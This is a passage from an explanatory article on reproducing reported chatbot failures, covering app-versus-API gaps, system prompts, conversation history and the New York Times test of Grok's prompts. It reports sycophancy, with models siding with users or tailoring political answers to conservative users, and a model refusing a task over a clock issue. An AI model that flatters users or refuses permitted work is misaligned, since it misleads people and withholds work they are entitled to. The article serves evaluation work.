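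| Claude Opus 4.6 | School science | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Choosing how a description continues | 88% | 91% |

The test on personal disputes measures flattery. The model read a person's account of a dispute and, separately, a rewritten version that reversed who was at fault. It lost a point if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 56% of disputes in the app but 27% through the API. A tester who used the API to check a complaint about flattery would have found the problem about half as common as it was in the app.

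Wang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulating system prompts to the API requests. They had prompts for five of the seven versions, not including Haiku. If the missing prompt had caused the gap, adding it should have made the gap much smaller. The average absolute gap was 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them.

The prompts made the API's answers less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 97.2% of the time without a prompt, 95.4% with one, and 94.8% in the app. With a prompt, the API was about as variable as the app, but its scores still differed from the app's. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting had no significant effect on accuracy.

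Wang and colleagues warn that the circulating prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The gap may also come from a different model snapshot, a filter or some other part of the app. Either way, a tester with such a prompt and an API account would not have reproduced the app's behaviour. The result doesn't mean that system prompts have little effect on failures in general, because most of these tests cover subjects such as school science, which developers have little reason to mention in a chatbot's prompt. A prompt with instructions about politics could change political answers much more.

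### Rebuilding the conversation

A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user said earlier, which a screenshot often leaves out. In the political audit, the scripted users sent seven messages, most of which revealed their views, before asking "So should abortion be legal?" DeepSeek V4 Flash usually declined to take a side, but when it took one, its average score was 0.1 for strongly conservative users and as high as 8.2 for others.

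Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. When the abortion question opened the conversation, it never took a position. A conservative user could therefore post a genuine screenshot of Claude taking a side on abortion, and readers who typed the same question into a new chat would get a refusal every time. Even with the right system prompt, they would need the seven earlier messages to reproduce the answer.

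Memory can have a similar effect. The parent in the painkiller example might have told Claude the child's weight weeks earlier. If the rerun lacks that memory, the model might ask for the weight instead of giving a dose, even with the July prompt.

When Grok replies on X, its input includes the thread, and many threads from July 2025 are gone. Old search results are also hard to recover, because the web has changed and a screenshot rarely shows the text that the search tool returned. A tester can make the runs comparable by saving one set of results and using it in every run, but the runs may still differ from the original conversation.

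The date is easier to restore because a tester can write the old one into the prompt. An agent can still read the real date from the computer, as happened in the coding-agent replays, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends a fake system clock.

### A newer model or a badly rebuilt prompt

When a rerun doesn't reproduce a failure, the tester needs to know whether the model has improved or the reconstruction has missed something. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi could not fully determine which had happened, even though the project's version history contained every instruction file from before each fix. The original failures had also happened with other models, including Claude Opus.

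If a reported failure doesn't recur on a newer model, the model may be less prone to it, or the rebuilt prompt may lack the trigger. Running the same prompt on an older model can help separate these explanations. If the failure appears there, the prompt contains enough to trigger it, and the newer model is probably less prone to it. If it appears on neither model, a missing trigger becomes more likely.

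Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reran two of the reported failures with a known prompt. In one, the agent had used em-dashes in a cover letter despite an instruction not to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used them in 2 of their 12 drafts, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used them in none of their 12. The newer models may have improved, but if all the models were equally likely to use em-dashes, both drafts containing them would still come from the older models about 24% of the time.

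In the other case, the agent had greatly overestimated how long its work would take. Sonnet 4.5 still did this in four of six runs, so the rebuilt instructions were good enough to trigger the failure. But Sonnet 5.5 refused the task because of the clock problem, so there was no result to compare.

The check also requires an older model that outsiders can still run. xAI has withdrawn Grok 3, so a tester who runs a 2025 prompt on Grok 4.3 and sees no failure can't tell whether the prompt is incomplete.

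If a failure appears in none of n runs, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as

1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>,

which is the rate at which a clean result would occur 5% of the time. For three runs, the number in most of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's comparisons, this is 63%. For 100 runs it is about 3%, and for 300 it is about 1%. The extra runs need not be expensive. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 300 would cost around $35.

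Very rare failures are much harder to reproduce. If a million people ask a chatbot the same question and the chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations, about 100 of them will see the bad answer, and some will probably post it. A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

A single screenshot also doesn't show how often the failure originally occurred. If the failure appears in 2% of reruns, the tester has shown that it can happen, but still doesn't know whether it happened to 2% of users at the time or to 40%.

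### The New York Times test of Grok's prompts

The New York Times test of xAI's published prompts came closest to rerunning Grok's past behaviour. According to The Decoder, the test's 41 political questions came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago.

According to WBUR (2025), the study covered thousands of answers. Asking 41 questions once under each of six prompts would produce only 246, so the reporters probably repeated the questions many times. That would make the result much stronger than a comparison of single replies.

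The prompts seem to have made a large difference to some answers. The Decoder reports that on 8 July Grok described the number of genders as "potentially infinite". By 11 July it called this idea "subjective fluff" and said there were only two. Between those dates, xAI had told it to be more independent and not to blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the trend on social issues was to the left, so the answer about genders went against it.

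A test like this can separate the effect of a new prompt from the effect of a new model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, around the time the prompt changed, so anyone who saw Grok's answers change that week could not tell which was responsible. If the reporters used the same model for every prompt, the differences they found must come mainly from the prompts. The Decoder does not name the model, and if the reporters changed it between prompts, their test could not separate the two effects either.

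The business version of Grok gave more neutral answers, which also suggests that the prompts were responsible, but it may differ from the public version in other ways.

The test provides much less evidence about what Grok told people on X. There the bot answers posts in a thread, often after searching X or the web, and the users may be joking, hostile or trying to provoke it. Survey questions sent through an API leave all of this out. The prefixes in xAI's API may also have affected the answers.

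WBUR describes a case in which a user on X asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", which is one of Musk's concerns. Musk's promise makes a deliberate change very likely, but the two replies don't show whether xAI changed the prompt, the model or something else, or how often Grok gave each answer.

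A tester could have asked Grok that question 100 times under the last prompt published before the change and 100 times under the next published prompt. If "low fertility rates" had become much more common, the published edit would have been enough to explain the new answer. If the answers had been about the same in both batches, the cause would probably have been an unpublished instruction or a change outside the prompt. Nobody can run that comparison properly now without the same model.

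### What to record

Users can make a later rerun much easier by saving the details while they still have them. A good failure report should include:

- The time, with the time zone.
- The product, including whether it was the app, the API or a bot on X, the model name on the screen, and which tools were on.
- The full transcript from the first message, along with any personal preferences and memories that could have affected the answer.
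- A shared link to the conversation, if the app offers one. The company hosts that copy, so it is harder to fake than a screenshot.
- The number of attempts, including those that produced a good answer.
- The prompt version, if the company publishes one. For xAI's repository, this means the file and commit. If there is no published prompt, the user can ask the chatbot for its instructions in the same conversation.

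The company has to supply the rest:

- A prompt identifier for each reply. Facchini argues that every API response should identify the exact model version, and companies could do the same for prompts. One option is a hash, a short code calculated from a text that changes if anyone alters even one character. If a company attached the hash to each reply and published the prompt later, anyone could check that the two match. The company would have to calculate it before filling in the date, or it would change every day.
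- Stored copies of old prompts, with every block that the software added and the dates on which each version was in use.
- Access to retired models. Facchini reports that Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists. That keeps a rerun possible in principle, but outsiders also need a way to send requests to those models, or someone at the company who will run the test for them.
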